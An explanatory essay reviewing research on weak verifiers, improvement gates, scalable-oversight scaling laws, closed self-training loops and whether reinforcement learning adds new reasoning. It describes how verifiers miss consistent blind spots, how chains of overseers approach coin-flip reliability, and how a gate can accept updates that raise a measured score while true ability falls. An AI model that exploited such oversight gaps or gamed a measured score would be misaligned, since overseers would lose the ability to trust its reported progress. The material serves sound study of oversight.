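*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a system that companies might use to save money. A cheap model, the student, answers every question. A more expensive model, the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer, and a teacher replaces the rejected ones. The company can then train the student on the replacements so that it needs less help in future.

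Suppose the student gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and the verifier misses 30% of the errors. It rejects 14 wrong answers and accepts the other 6. If it also accepts all 80 correct answers, 6 of the 86 accepted answers (7%) are wrong, and all 6 are errors the verifier can't detect.

Now suppose that training on the teacher's replacements works perfectly. The student corrects the 14 errors that the verifier caught, but nothing in its training indicates that the other 6 are wrong. Its own error rate falls from 20% to 6%, and the verifier now accepts all its answers. Customers still get 6 wrong answers in every 100, the same as before, because the teacher was already fixing the other 14.

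The student has really improved at the task, but only as far as the verifier can detect its errors. Rajput and colleagues write q₀ for the student's initial error rate and β₀ for the share of those errors that the verifier initially misses, which they call the blind-spot rate. They predict that the delivered error rate settles at or below roughly q₀β₀, here 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, but stays above zero.

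The argument depends on the verifier missing the same errors every time. If it missed 30% of errors at random, a second independent check would catch about 4 of the remaining 6. The student could also correct some of the 6 on its own, because learning from one mistake often helps with similar ones. But if developers also train the student on the answers the verifier accepted, they teach it the 6 wrong answers as though they were right.

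To measure blind spots in real models, Rajput and colleagues had OpenAI models verify the answers of student models, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, on maths problems. The problems had known solutions, which the verifiers weren't shown. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini missed 12% of the errors made by the smallest student, which has half a billion parameters, and 55% of those made by a student with 14 billion. The rate was about the same for the three largest students. More capable students seem to make more convincing mistakes, which fits the earlier finding by Song and colleagues that the generation-verification gap narrows as the answering model improves.

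A higher blind-spot rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors get through. If a weak student is wrong 60% of the time and the verifier misses 12% of its errors, about 7 answers in 100 are wrong and accepted. If a strong student is wrong 10% of the time and the verifier misses 55% of its errors, between 5 and 6 in 100 are. The strong student is safer to use, but the verifier is less useful for finding the errors it still makes.

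On hard MATH problems, GPT-4o mini missed 42% of a 7-billion-parameter student's errors, while GPT-4.1, a better verifier, missed about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected many correct ones too.

When Rajput and colleagues trained students on the replacements, the students got worse. With a 7-billion-parameter student on GSM8K, the error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. The verifier didn't change, so none of this came from verifier drift. The result shows that a verifier can fail to detect damage. It can't confirm the predicted floor, because that prediction applies to a student that improves. The result also comes from a single training run, although the gap between 3% and 14% is too large to attribute to chance.

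Rajput and colleagues instead tested the floor in a simulation, with a simple classifier as the student and a verifier that approved everything in one region of the inputs. The delivered error rate fell from 33% to 25% and stopped there, while the verifier's estimate was about 5%. With a perfect verifier, the error rate fell to zero. They acknowledge that some kind of floor follows almost automatically from this design. The fall from 33% to 25% is more informative, because the student was correcting errors that nobody had pointed out to it. The student went beyond its training signal on a small scale, but not far enough to remove the blind spot.

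Using four verifiers with different blind regions, and rejecting an answer if any of them marked it wrong, lowered the floor to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth lowered it only to 22%, because most of those checks fell outside the verifier's blind region.

### A limit on accepting only and all improvements

Better verifiers reduce blind spots, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can remove them for every possible update. A gate here is a program that looks at an old AI system and a proposed replacement, and must always finish with a decision to accept or reject. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

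Either property is easy to get alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a gate that accepts everything is complete. To show that no gate can have both, suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The old program outputs 0. The proposed replacement works as follows:

- It first runs the gate on the old program and itself.
- If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
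- If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

The gate either accepts a program that is no better than the old one or rejects a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code, as this one does.

Moser and colleagues say the result is close to Rice's theorem, a classical theorem about what programs can determine about other programs. They extend the result to gates that use random numbers and to gates that only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome program harder to write, but such a program still exists. The result doesn't apply to a gate that consults a human, and it doesn't mean that systems can't improve. In the case where the gate rejects the new program, that program is better than the old one, but the gate can't establish this.

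Limiting the checking restores both guarantees in a weaker form. If the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, runs each for a fixed time, and counts only answers that arrive in time, it can test every proposal and find an improvement if there is one. The trick with the self-referring program fails because running the gate takes longer than the time allowed, so the program scores 0. But the guarantees now apply to the measured score, which may differ from the true one.

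Moser and colleagues show how far the two can diverge. In their example, a program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but breaks its solution to another.

| Updates accepted | Right in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
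| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update the gate accepts is an improvement by the gate's own measure, yet the program loses half of its ability. This happens without any attempt to deceive the gate. The example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it shows that a score that rises in every round proves little about the true score. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

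This second result matters more for amplification. Developers already test models on a limited number of questions for a limited time, so they rarely face the self-referring program. But what they measure differs from what they want, and the difference can grow over repeated rounds.

### Oversight as the difference in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger system. They treat oversight as a game and rate both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating at the game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

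1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 100 points higher wins 64% of the time. These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues assume that this skill stays flat until a model has enough general ability to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when more ability no longer helps. They measure general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

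In their debate game, two models argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a third judged who was right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Results were similar on two other question sets, but on a fourth neither skill changed much with capability. This suggests that improving the judge helps debate and that stronger debaters don't cancel the gain.

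Engels and colleagues predict much less success when the difference is large. They consider a chain in which each model, once checked, oversees a stronger one, much as in bootstrapping. Every step has to succeed, so the risk of failure compounds. For a general difference of 400 points, they estimate that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time with the best number of steps, compared with 50% for a judge who flips a coin.

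This estimate goes beyond the data. The debate models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no judge in the experiment faced debaters 400 points stronger. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, though a mistake in one could affect the next. The estimate is better evidence that a chain of overseers can become unreliable than for any particular success rate.

Nobody in these debates trained a model on the judge's verdicts. A judge that does little better than chance might still teach a strong student something, because the student can average out random errors or draw on its own knowledge. But the judge can't confirm that this has happened.

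Suppose a weak overseer labels 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. One student agrees with the overseer on 65 of those 70 and corrects 25 of its 30 mistakes, so it gets 90 right. A second student agrees on only 45 of the 70 and corrects just 5 mistakes, so it gets 50 right, no better than guessing. Both students agree with the overseer on 70 questions, so an overseer with only its own labels to grade by would give them the same grade.

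A weak overseer may therefore limit what people can trust a model to do without limiting what the model can learn. This undermines the third premise of the objection that the method can't produce superhuman systems. It also weakens the reassurance, because the overseer can't tell which of the two students it has trained. If it cautiously keeps only students that agree with it on nearly everything, it will reject both and choose one that has copied its 30 mistakes.

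## Whether a closed loop can add information

The first premise of the argument for a ceiling is that everything training adds to the model comes from the overseer. One way to test this is to remove the overseer. In a closed loop, the model writes and judges its own training data, and no new data, environment, independent checker or person from outside affects the result. If the premise is true, training in a closed loop should add nothing. A theorem from information theory concerns what a model can know about the world, which is different from what it can do, so it doesn't prove that such training adds nothing, although it may seem to.

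### Mutual information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit when both answers are equally likely. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, learning its location provides three bits, because three such questions are enough to find it. A hint that narrows the search to four boxes has one bit of mutual information with the location.

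An unreliable hint carries less information than a reliable one. Suppose a model has read one newspaper report of a match between two equally good teams, and such reports name the right winner 90% of the time. A perfectly reliable report would carry one bit of information about the winner, but this one carries only 0.53 bits.

The data processing inequality says that nobody can increase this number by working on the report. Write W for the fact about the world, D for the data about it, and Z for anything computed from D, with or without random choices. If Z depends on W only through D, then

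I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. There are two ways to add up what D and Z together reveal about W:

I(W; D) + I(W; Z | D) = I(W; Z) + I(W; D | Z)

The bar means "for someone who already has". The second term on the left is zero, because Z reveals nothing more about W to someone who has D. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(W; Z) can't exceed I(W; D). A translation of the newspaper report, a summary of it, or a vote among a million people who have read only that report can't carry more than 0.53 bits about who won.

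### From one step to many rounds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the inequality to self-training. Write M_t for the model in round t and D_t for the data it generates. They assume that generation and training use nothing related to W except the current model. Both can involve chance, as long as the chance has nothing to do with W. The argument then takes four steps:

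1. D_t comes from M_t and chance, so it carries no more information about W than M_t does.
2. M_t and D_t together therefore carry exactly as much as M_t alone.
3. The next model, M_{t+1}, comes from M_t and D_t, so I(W; M_{t+1}) ≤ I(W; M_t).
4. The same is true in every round, so no later model carries more information about W than the first one did.

The model may still become more accurate. Given the report, it assigns the reported winner a probability of 90%. If it samples its answers from that distribution, it names the reported winner 90% of the time and is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If developers then train it on the majority of its own answers, it always names the reported winner and is right 90% of the time. Like other sharpening, this makes better use of information the model already had. But further rounds can't raise its accuracy above 90%, because every copy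 relies on the same report.

The loop can also lose information. If the next model starts from scratch and learns only one sampled answer, it keeps 0.32 of the 0.53 bits.

### What opens the loop

Wang and colleagues name two things that break their assumption: external data and checks against true answers. Li and colleagues add environments, fixed rubrics and judges that don't change with the model. When an outside signal S affects training, the limit for each round becomes

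I(W; M_{t+1}) ≤ I(W; M_t) + I(W; S | M_t).

The last term is the information S gives about W that the model doesn't already contain. If someone who watched the match marks the model's answer right or wrong, the mark supplies the missing 0.47 bits and makes the winner certain. Random sampling helps by producing varied answers for the signal to select from, but it is not itself an outside signal.

Signals differ in what they can contribute:

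| Signal | What it can add |
|---|---|
| New data, or an experiment | Facts that the model didn't have |
| A person | Whatever the person knows or can find out |
| Game rules, a proof checker or tests for code | Verdicts that follow from the rules or tests |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | Information that later models have lost, but nothing the starting model lacked |
| A vote among copies of the current model | Nothing |

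The frozen copy is a borderline case. Li and colleagues count a frozen judge as an outside signal because it doesn't change with the model. But if the judge is the starting model, the inequality still applies to the judge and the later models together, so they can't contain more information about the world than the starting model did.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "closed loop" differently, for systems that improve without human review, even if a program tests the results. It reports that self-improvement has been strongest with formal verifiers and weakest when models rely only on their own assessment. This fits the inequality, but formal verifiers also exist mainly for tasks where improvement is easy to measure.

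### Ability without new information

The proof checker in the table has fixed, public rules, so someone with unlimited time could work out all its verdicts in advance. The verdicts would give that person no information. Models can still learn a great deal from proof checkers because they don't have unlimited time.

Mutual information does not measure the work needed to extract it. By this measure, anyone who has the number 8,633 already has its factors, 89 and 97. The same is true of a 600-digit product of two large primes, although nobody knows a practical way to factor it. Being able to find those factors would be a remarkable ability, even though they would add no information to the number.

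Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give an example that measures the effect of limited effort in bits. A prize is in one of 1,024 boxes, so the full row of boxes determines its location, which is worth ten bits. Someone who opens half the boxes has a 50% chance of finding the prize and learning all ten bits. Otherwise, 512 boxes remain and they have learned one bit, so the average is 5.5 bits. Opening the rest would give all ten, even though the row never changed.

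AlphaZero is a much larger example of the same point. Like a similar method, Expert Iteration, it starts with a neural network that plays badly. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network learns to predict the search's choices, and AlphaZero's network also learns to predict who will win. The improved network then makes the next search better. This is amplification followed by distillation, with a search program in the role that a team led by a person has in iterated amplification.

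AlphaZero learns chess without using human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that its learning algorithm and the rules of chess are both simple to describe, yet the trained network takes up megabytes and plays at a superhuman level. Standard information theory implies that the network learned almost nothing.

The data processing inequality holds for AlphaZero, but it doesn't constrain how well AlphaZero plays. The rules of the game determine which moves are good, so once the rules are known, there is no information about good moves left to gain or lose. The inequality therefore holds whether the player is a beginner or a champion.

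The first premise can therefore be about information or about ability. It is true of AlphaZero if it is about information, because everything the network learned follows from the rules. The argument for a ceiling needs it to be about ability, since the conclusion is about what a model can do. That version is false for AlphaZero, because the program that applies the rules can't play well and most of the skill came from computation.

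Computation can take the place of new information when something reliable separates good results from bad ones. AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to determine who won. Yudkowsky's imagined Go network never receives that result, so it can use just as much computation and only converge faster on its own mistaken evaluations.

### What a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that depends on how much computation a learner can afford. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data and runs within a time limit T. For each one, they add the length of the program, |P|, to the average number of bits needed to record the data D with the program's help. The best program, P\*, has the smallest total:

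P\* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

The length of P\* is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure this learner can extract. The remaining bits are the "time-bounded entropy", the part that looks random to this learner.

For example, suppose a dataset has a million bits. A 100-bit program finds a few simple patterns and leaves 900,000 bits to record, for a total of 900,100. A 50,000-bit program finds many more patterns and leaves 600,000, for a total of 650,000. If no other program has a smaller total, the epiplexity is the length of the second program, 50,000 bits. A learner without enough time to run that program would have to use the first and get only 100 bits of structure.

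Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives heads and tails equal chances. A pattern that repeats forever also has almost none, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. Epiplexity is high only when a long program improves predictions enough to offset its extra length.

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A rough estimate comes from how much, and for how long, a network's predictions improve during training.

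The researchers tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a rule that sets a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The rule is a table with eight entries. For each of three rules, they applied the rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
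|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow and continuing | Medium | High |

For rules 15, 30 and 54 alike, the first row and the rule completely determine the last row, so standard information theory makes no distinction between the three datasets. In practice, a real learner had little to learn from rule 15, saw what looked like noise in rule 30, and took a long time to learn the structure in rule 54.

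A model's own computation can therefore create data worth learning from, even without outside input. But Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure in the data is useful for any particular task. For example, a model could learn a lot about rule 54 without improving at anything else.

### Loops with and without outside evidence

Zenil and colleagues compared closed and open loops. They listed 11,250 simple rules for generating sequences of 0s and 1s, and chose 48 of them as targets. A search program received the first eight digits of a target sequence and looked for rules that fitted them. It then had 14 rounds to add more digits to its evidence, one per round. In the closed loop, it added a digit predicted by its current top-ranked rule. In one open loop, it received the true value of a randomly chosen digit. In the other, it requested the true value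 of the digit for which the predictions of its leading candidate rules differed most.

| Loop | Later digits predicted correctly | Targets identified |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| True digits, chosen at random | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| True digits, chosen by the program | 100% | 48 of 48 |

In every loop, the program's favoured rule fitted all the evidence the program had accepted. In the closed loop, this showed only that the rule was consistent with the program's own outputs, and the program's predictions were barely better than chance.

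Much of this result follows from counting. Telling 11,250 rules apart takes at least 13.5 bits, but the closed loop had only eight throughout. The other two loops ended with 22 true digits. Zenil and colleagues call the source of these digits a verifier, but it supplied new data instead of checking answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a checker would help, and it didn't involve a language model.

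In another of their experiments, the program searched through longer and longer rules using the same 16 digits of evidence, and its predictions improved. With the largest search, the best method correctly predicted 75% of the next 64 digits, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained on the same 16. However, the search methods also had the list of possible rules, which the network lacked, so the improvement from searching further is better evidence than the comparison with the network.

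Li and colleagues describe a closed loop that did use a language model. They trained a judge to work out from a conversation what the user wanted, such as a short reply or a certain format, and then decide whether a response met those requirements. They trained each new version of the judge on the previous version's verdicts. Each version's criticisms looked reasonable on their own, but the judge accepted fewer of the same responses in every round, until it rejected nearly all of them.

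Li and colleagues say that the data processing inequality predicts this, but it implies only that the judge can't learn more about what users want. It doesn't explain why the judge became stricter instead of more lenient, or why it changed at all. They also give no figures, because the observation comes from unfinished work. The observation still shows a danger for any loop with a changing judge, because a developer who watched only the acceptance rate would conclude that the responses were getting worse.

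Opening a loop doesn't guarantee improvement either. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems for 15 rounds, checking its answers against the true ones. Accuracy on other problems rose to 43% in the fourth round, then fell to 29% by the fifteenth. The average number of different correct solutions among eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The true answers made this an open loop, although Wang and colleagues present the decline as that of a closed one. The inequality therefore can't explain the decline, which must have come from how the training used its data.

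They also propose a warning sign. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's. In all six methods they tested, this measure fell close to zero one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping when it stayed low for two rounds raised average accuracy from 39% to 46%. The measure detects only whether text is new, so a model that produced new but false text in every round wouldn't trigger the warning.

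### Zenil's claim about language models

Zenil and colleagues draw a broad conclusion about AI from results like these. Language models learn mainly by imitating text. A model trained to imitate its own text can at best reproduce itself exactly, so imitation gives it no way to improve.

In practice, the copies may get worse. In a simple model where each generation consists only of N random samples from the last, each round removes on average 1/N of the remaining variety. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original variety remains after 100 rounds.

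Some researchers conclude that language models retrained on their own output won't set off runaway self-improvement. They argue that this would also require a system to build explicit models of how things work, such as programs or equations, and test them against something independent. They call this "symbolic model synthesis".

They support part of the argument with tests of 26 language models on predicting sequences of digits. None of the models matched an ideal predictor that considers every program in a large class and gives more weight to shorter ones. These tests don't settle the matter, because a model can fall short of this ideal and still improve itself.

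The best reply to Zenil and colleagues is that their own concessions limit their claim to a system that imitates its own output without selecting or testing any of it. Developers have little reason to build such a system. Zenil and colleagues agree that self-play, proof checkers and tests for code provide independent checks, and that a neural network could learn to build and test explicit models without a separate symbolic component. They also say that the newest systems from leading developers are no longer purely statistical language models.

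Selection can help even without an outside check, as it did when Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that the model itself had judged. Zenil and colleagues could answer that selection is an extra ingredient, since they count anything that moves a model in a useful direction as part of the learning system. But counting this way makes their claim hard to refute, because any successful system must have such an ingredient.

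Their argument is more convincing for open-ended work, where no fixed rules decide what counts as success. A system investigating an unfamiliar physical process has to choose what to measure and which tests would expose its errors. If it also revises its own standards of success, it may drift like the judge that Li and colleagues trained. Using a judge from the same model family may not prevent this. In the digit tests, models from the same family deviated from the ideal predictor in more similar ways than models from different families did, although Zenil and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory.

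### What the human adds to amplification

In iterated amplification, a person who answers questions in every round keeps the loop open, because they can contribute knowledge the model lacks, look things up or run an experiment. Some of what the person knows may still never reach the model. In Christiano's example of the random function, the person, H, stores the answers, but the procedure ends before anyone can ask for them all.

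The person may also contribute little information. Ten thousand yes-or-no judgments carry at most 10,000 bits, which is less than a one-page text file. In the 2018 experiment, H was a short program, so the model could learn no more about splitting problems from H's thousands of examples than the program itself contained. If a model trained this way becomes highly capable, most of its ability must have come from computation or from what it learned before the overseer got involved.

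Replacing the person with a learned predictor, like H′ in the 2018 experiment, can close the loop. Suppose H stops answering after the fifth round. H′ can still pass on to the model what it learned from H, but no later model can contain more information about the world than the fifth model and H′ contained together. If H′ also trains on the team's own answers, it may drift as the judge did.

Christiano and colleagues avoided this by training H′ on new answers from H throughout. An answer adds information only if H′ couldn't already predict it with certainty, so it makes sense to ask H about cases where H′ is unsure. Some questions should still be random, because H′ may be confident and wrong if it has drifted.

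A calculation by Zenil and colleagues suggests how often H would have to answer. They treat each new model as a mixture of the old model and a fixed outside source. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the error remains forever. H's share of the answers can therefore shrink towards zero, provided it doesn't shrink too fast.

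This calculation ignores random error in the outside answers. That error also becomes negligible if the number of outside answers per round keeps growing, even as their share of the total falls. Real training is far more complicated than mixing two sources, so the exact shares are not a guide for practice. But the calculation suggests that the person's total workload might keep growing even when the model does almost everything.

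An overseer who stays involved may still be unable to judge the results, just as a novice who knows the rules of Go can't judge AlphaZero's moves.

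## New solutions or likelier old ones: the test by repeated sampling

AlphaZero's network starts out playing badly, so any skill it has at the end must have come from training. A language model's gains are harder to interpret because the model has already learned from a great deal of maths and code before developers apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If it then scores higher, it may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

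The score on a single attempt can't distinguish these possibilities. Suppose training raises a model's average on 100 problems from 10% to 60%. The model may have solved ten of the problems every time before training, then learned to solve fifty more. Or it may have solved sixty of them about one time in six and now solves those sixty every time, which sharpening alone could produce.

### How pass@k works

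To tell the cases apart, researchers give the base model, meaning the model as it was before the training in question, many attempts at each problem. They then measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem on one in six attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. A base model that could solve sixty problems at this rate would therefore solve about 57 of them within 16 attempts, while one that could only ever solve ten would stay at ten.

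The measure can also reveal losses, for example if a base model is right 1% of the time on every problem, while a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 16 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 47% | 60% |
| 128 | 72% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 92 attempts. The trained model is still the better choice for a single attempt, but it can no longer solve 40% of the problems.

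In practice, researchers don't know p. They sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible selections of k answers would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%. When k equals n, each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, and one lucky answer is enough for it to count as solved. A pass@k curve is therefore least reliable at the largest values of k.

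### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in three subjects.

| Subject | Starting models | Trained versions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
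| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Maths with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

The researchers sampled up to 128 answers per problem on the easier maths tests and up to 1,024 on AIME and AMC, two American maths competitions. They gave both versions of each model the same instructions, without worked examples.

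The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the strongest trained models led by nearly 30 points on the first attempt but still fell behind. Code and image problems showed the same pattern.

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models couldn't. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, both models solved 19, the base model alone solved four more, and the trained model alone solved one.

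Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR, as developers then practised it, made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. They also argue that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Those answers were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical answers.

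This last argument is weak, partly because the sample is small and partly because it relies on perplexity, an average over all tokens that can be low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which the base model would pick 990 with near certainty and the other ten with a probability of 1% each. The perplexity is 1.05, where 1 means perfect prediction, yet the base model would make all ten choices about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

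### Longer training and other algorithms

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves, using 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, and tested it on 821 others. The table shows how training with GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, changed the model.

| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | Test problems, k = 1 | Test problems, k = 256 |
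|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the single-attempt improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, while the score at k = 256 barely fell. The next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by only three points and lowered the score at k = 256 by more than four, a loss that a developer tracking only the single-attempt score would have missed.

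Five other algorithms gave similar results, and the differences at k = 256 were often tiny. On the Omni-MATH test, three of the six trained models scored above the base model, by at most 0.6 points. On MATH500, all six did, by up to 1.2 points. These shorter runs are better described as a tie, so the claim that base models always win with enough attempts is too strong for them.

The trained models also fell well short of the base model's potential. The best of the six answered 28% of the test problems correctly in one attempt, 41 percentage points below the share the base model solved within 256 attempts. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight preserved more of the solutions, but the base model still did better. Making the trained model's answers more random, to match the base model's variety, didn't close the gap either.

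### Learning from a stronger model

DeepSeek had distilled a stronger and much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, into Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training the smaller model on R1's long written solutions. The distilled model stayed well above the base model across the whole curve, unlike the RLVR version of the same base model. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that a teacher can supply ways of reasoning that the student didn't have.

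The two kinds of training differed in other ways besides the source of the answers, such as the amount of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's contribution. But a plausible reason for the difference is that RLVR can reward only what the model itself writes, while a student can learn from a teacher's solutions that it would almost never write itself. Iterated amplification has the same advantage, because the team writes the answers.

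If Yue and colleagues are right, the limit on RLVR comes from the model, not the overseer, as with the proof checker when no attempt was valid. They suggest that pretraining both helps and confines the model. There are far more possible texts than games of Go, so a model exploring at random would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes success likely enough to learn from, but also keeps the model's attempts close to what it would have written anyway.

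This gives some support to the objection that such training can't produce superhuman systems, though for a reason unrelated to the overseer's intelligence. It gives little reassurance that the model will stay within what its overseer can judge, because a base model may already occasionally produce solutions that its overseer couldn't assess.

### What a crossing shows

When a base model has a higher pass@k than its trained version, the base model is more likely to solve at least some problems within k attempts. Training has therefore made correct solutions to those problems rarer, but it may also have added solutions to others. A trained model that learned to solve 20 problems its base model couldn't, but lost the ability to solve 30 others, would still have a lower pass@k.

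To separate gains from losses, researchers have to compare the models problem by problem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues did this in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) for maths, science, code, logic and factual questions. They sampled 256 to 8,192 attempts per problem, depending on the model and subject, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt passed.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only after training | Only before training | Solved by neither |
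|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR 7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every trained model gained some problems but lost more, and most still solved nearly everything they had solved before. Some of the changes are probably luck. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, and training doesn't change this rate. If the model gets 8,192 attempts before training and another 8,192 after, the problem has a 23% chance of looking like a gain and the same chance of looking like a loss. Such errors should roughly balance, so they can't explain why ProRL lost 163 problems and gained only 36, but they could easily explain the difference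 between Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains.

The losses are also not an unavoidable price of making correct answers likelier. Wu and colleagues analyse an idealised form of RLVR that raises the reward while staying as close to the base model as possible. If the base model gives answer y with probability q(y), the trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

q(y) × exp(βR(y)),

where R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets the strength of the training. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are correct and exp(β) is 99. After training, half the answers are correct, and every correct answer is exactly 50 times as likely as before, including the rarest. In this ideal case, pass@k can't fall for any k.

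Pure reweighting of old solutions would therefore never make the curves cross. Real training departs from this ideal because it samples only a few answers to each problem and strengthens the correct ones, and a change that helps with one problem can hurt performance on another. A crossing is evidence of this damage, but much weaker evidence about whether training also produced new solutions.

A crossing also does not mean that the base model is more useful. If only one of its 1,024 answers is correct, finding it requires a reliable check. With such a check, the extra solutions could be useful.

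### Every answer has some probability

*The Invisible Leash* also contains a theorem that seems to settle the question. If a base model gives a correct answer with probability zero, it will never produce that answer in training, so the checker can never reward the answer, and its probability stays at zero.

But language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, because softmax, the function that turns their scores into probabilities, leaves every token with at least a tiny chance. Any text of finite length is therefore possible, and the theorem rules nothing out, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Yue and colleagues similarly concede that picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

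Another weakness of the theorem is that it treats each answer separately. A network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of others it has never tried. This is how a network can get better at problems that weren't in its training data.

Wu and colleagues make the question meaningful by setting a threshold, such as one chance in 10,000, and treating anything rarer as out of reach. Whether an ability counts as new then depends on the threshold, and in some of their tests the choice matters a great deal. On one set of dice puzzles, ProRL solved every problem within 32 attempts, and its base model solved them all within 8,192. Had the test stopped at 256 attempts, when the base model had solved only 36% of them, training would have seemed to add the ability to solve the rest.

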